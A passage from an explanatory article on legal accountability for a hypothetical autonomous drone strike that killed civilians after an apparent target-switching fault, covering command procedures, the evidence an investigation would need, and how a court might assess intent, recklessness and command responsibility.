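| Legal script | The legal officer asks five questions, such as whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. | The questions and the commander's acknowledgement |
| After-action review | The unit records the model, its confidence, the checks and any flags. | A file to compare with other strikes |

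The article gives no results from trying these suggestions. Thirty seconds is too short for five questions, since it leaves six seconds for each question and its answer. Under pressure, people could easily go through the script without thinking.

If the unit had used the bias flag at the river, it would have applied to the drone, because the drone's software was new. But the flag only changes the paperwork and can trigger a review afterwards; it does not stop a strike. A drone that may lose its link needs a stricter rule that automatically tightens its limits when it gets new software, until the unit has tested that software. The article also recommends that Defence set rules for when a change to a model requires a new legal review.

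These procedures would make it harder for commanders to claim ignorance, because they would already have acknowledged that a model is new. That is fair if they could have refused, and the article says, "You can say no."

### Records an investigation would need

The drone destroyed its own memory when it hit the van, and jamming had stopped it from transmitting what it saw. Investigators would have to piece the attack together from other records:

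- video and positions from the scouting drones, with accurate times;
- a recording of the operator's screen and commands, and the time the link dropped;
- the play as the leader wrote it, and the instructions the drone received;
- the exact software version, with its release notes and known faults;
- test reports, including the conditions nobody tested;
- training records and fault reports, which in this case would lack the operator's complaint;
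- patrol reports, approvals and legal advice, with a record of who had read them.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders prepare an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous system. The idea comes from documents in which patients record their wishes in case they become unable to speak for themselves. At the river, a single directive could record the orders, the limits and the name of the person who accepted them.

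With the original software, engineers could restage the scene and count how often the mark jumps to a van. This would show how likely the fault was, but could not prove that it caused this attack. The drone could provide better evidence by sending a short log to a nearby scouting drone before impact, over a short-range link that is harder to jam.

There is no time limit on prosecuting war crimes, so armies should keep old software and the means to run it for decades as evidence. The army and its supplier would hold nearly all of this evidence, and both have reasons to want someone else blamed, so an outside investigator would need the power to demand it.

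### What a court would have to decide

No court appears to have ruled on an attack like this one. A court would first have to establish whether the software switched targets or the operator marked the van by mistake.

It would then have to decide whether there was a crime. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and according to Spadaro, the court's appeals judges have read this as requiring virtual certainty about what will happen. The developer's trials suggest a 7.5 per cent chance of a switch when a vehicle passes in front of the target, which is far below that. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" for attacks on civilians, and the ICRC's commentary interprets this to include recklessness. Someone who launched the drone knowing about both the fault and the farmers might well be reckless, but nobody here knew about both.

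If the operator and the platoon leader committed no crime, the commander has no command responsibility for one. A court could still ask whether passing on the patrol's report was a feasible precaution, and it probably was. If so, the state might be responsible for the breach, and national military law might punish the commander for negligence. The developer's case would be harder to decide, because a court would have to determine whether the law of war covers work that may have taken place in peacetime, and whether that work caused the deaths.

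A second accident would be different because, as Spadaro points out, the first malfunction puts operators and their superiors on notice, and a superior may then have to ground the weapon until it is fixed. If the same battalion flew the same software near a road a week later and killed another family, its commander could hardly claim not to have known. But a commander in another battalion might never have heard about the van, and a court would have to decide whether that commander should have.
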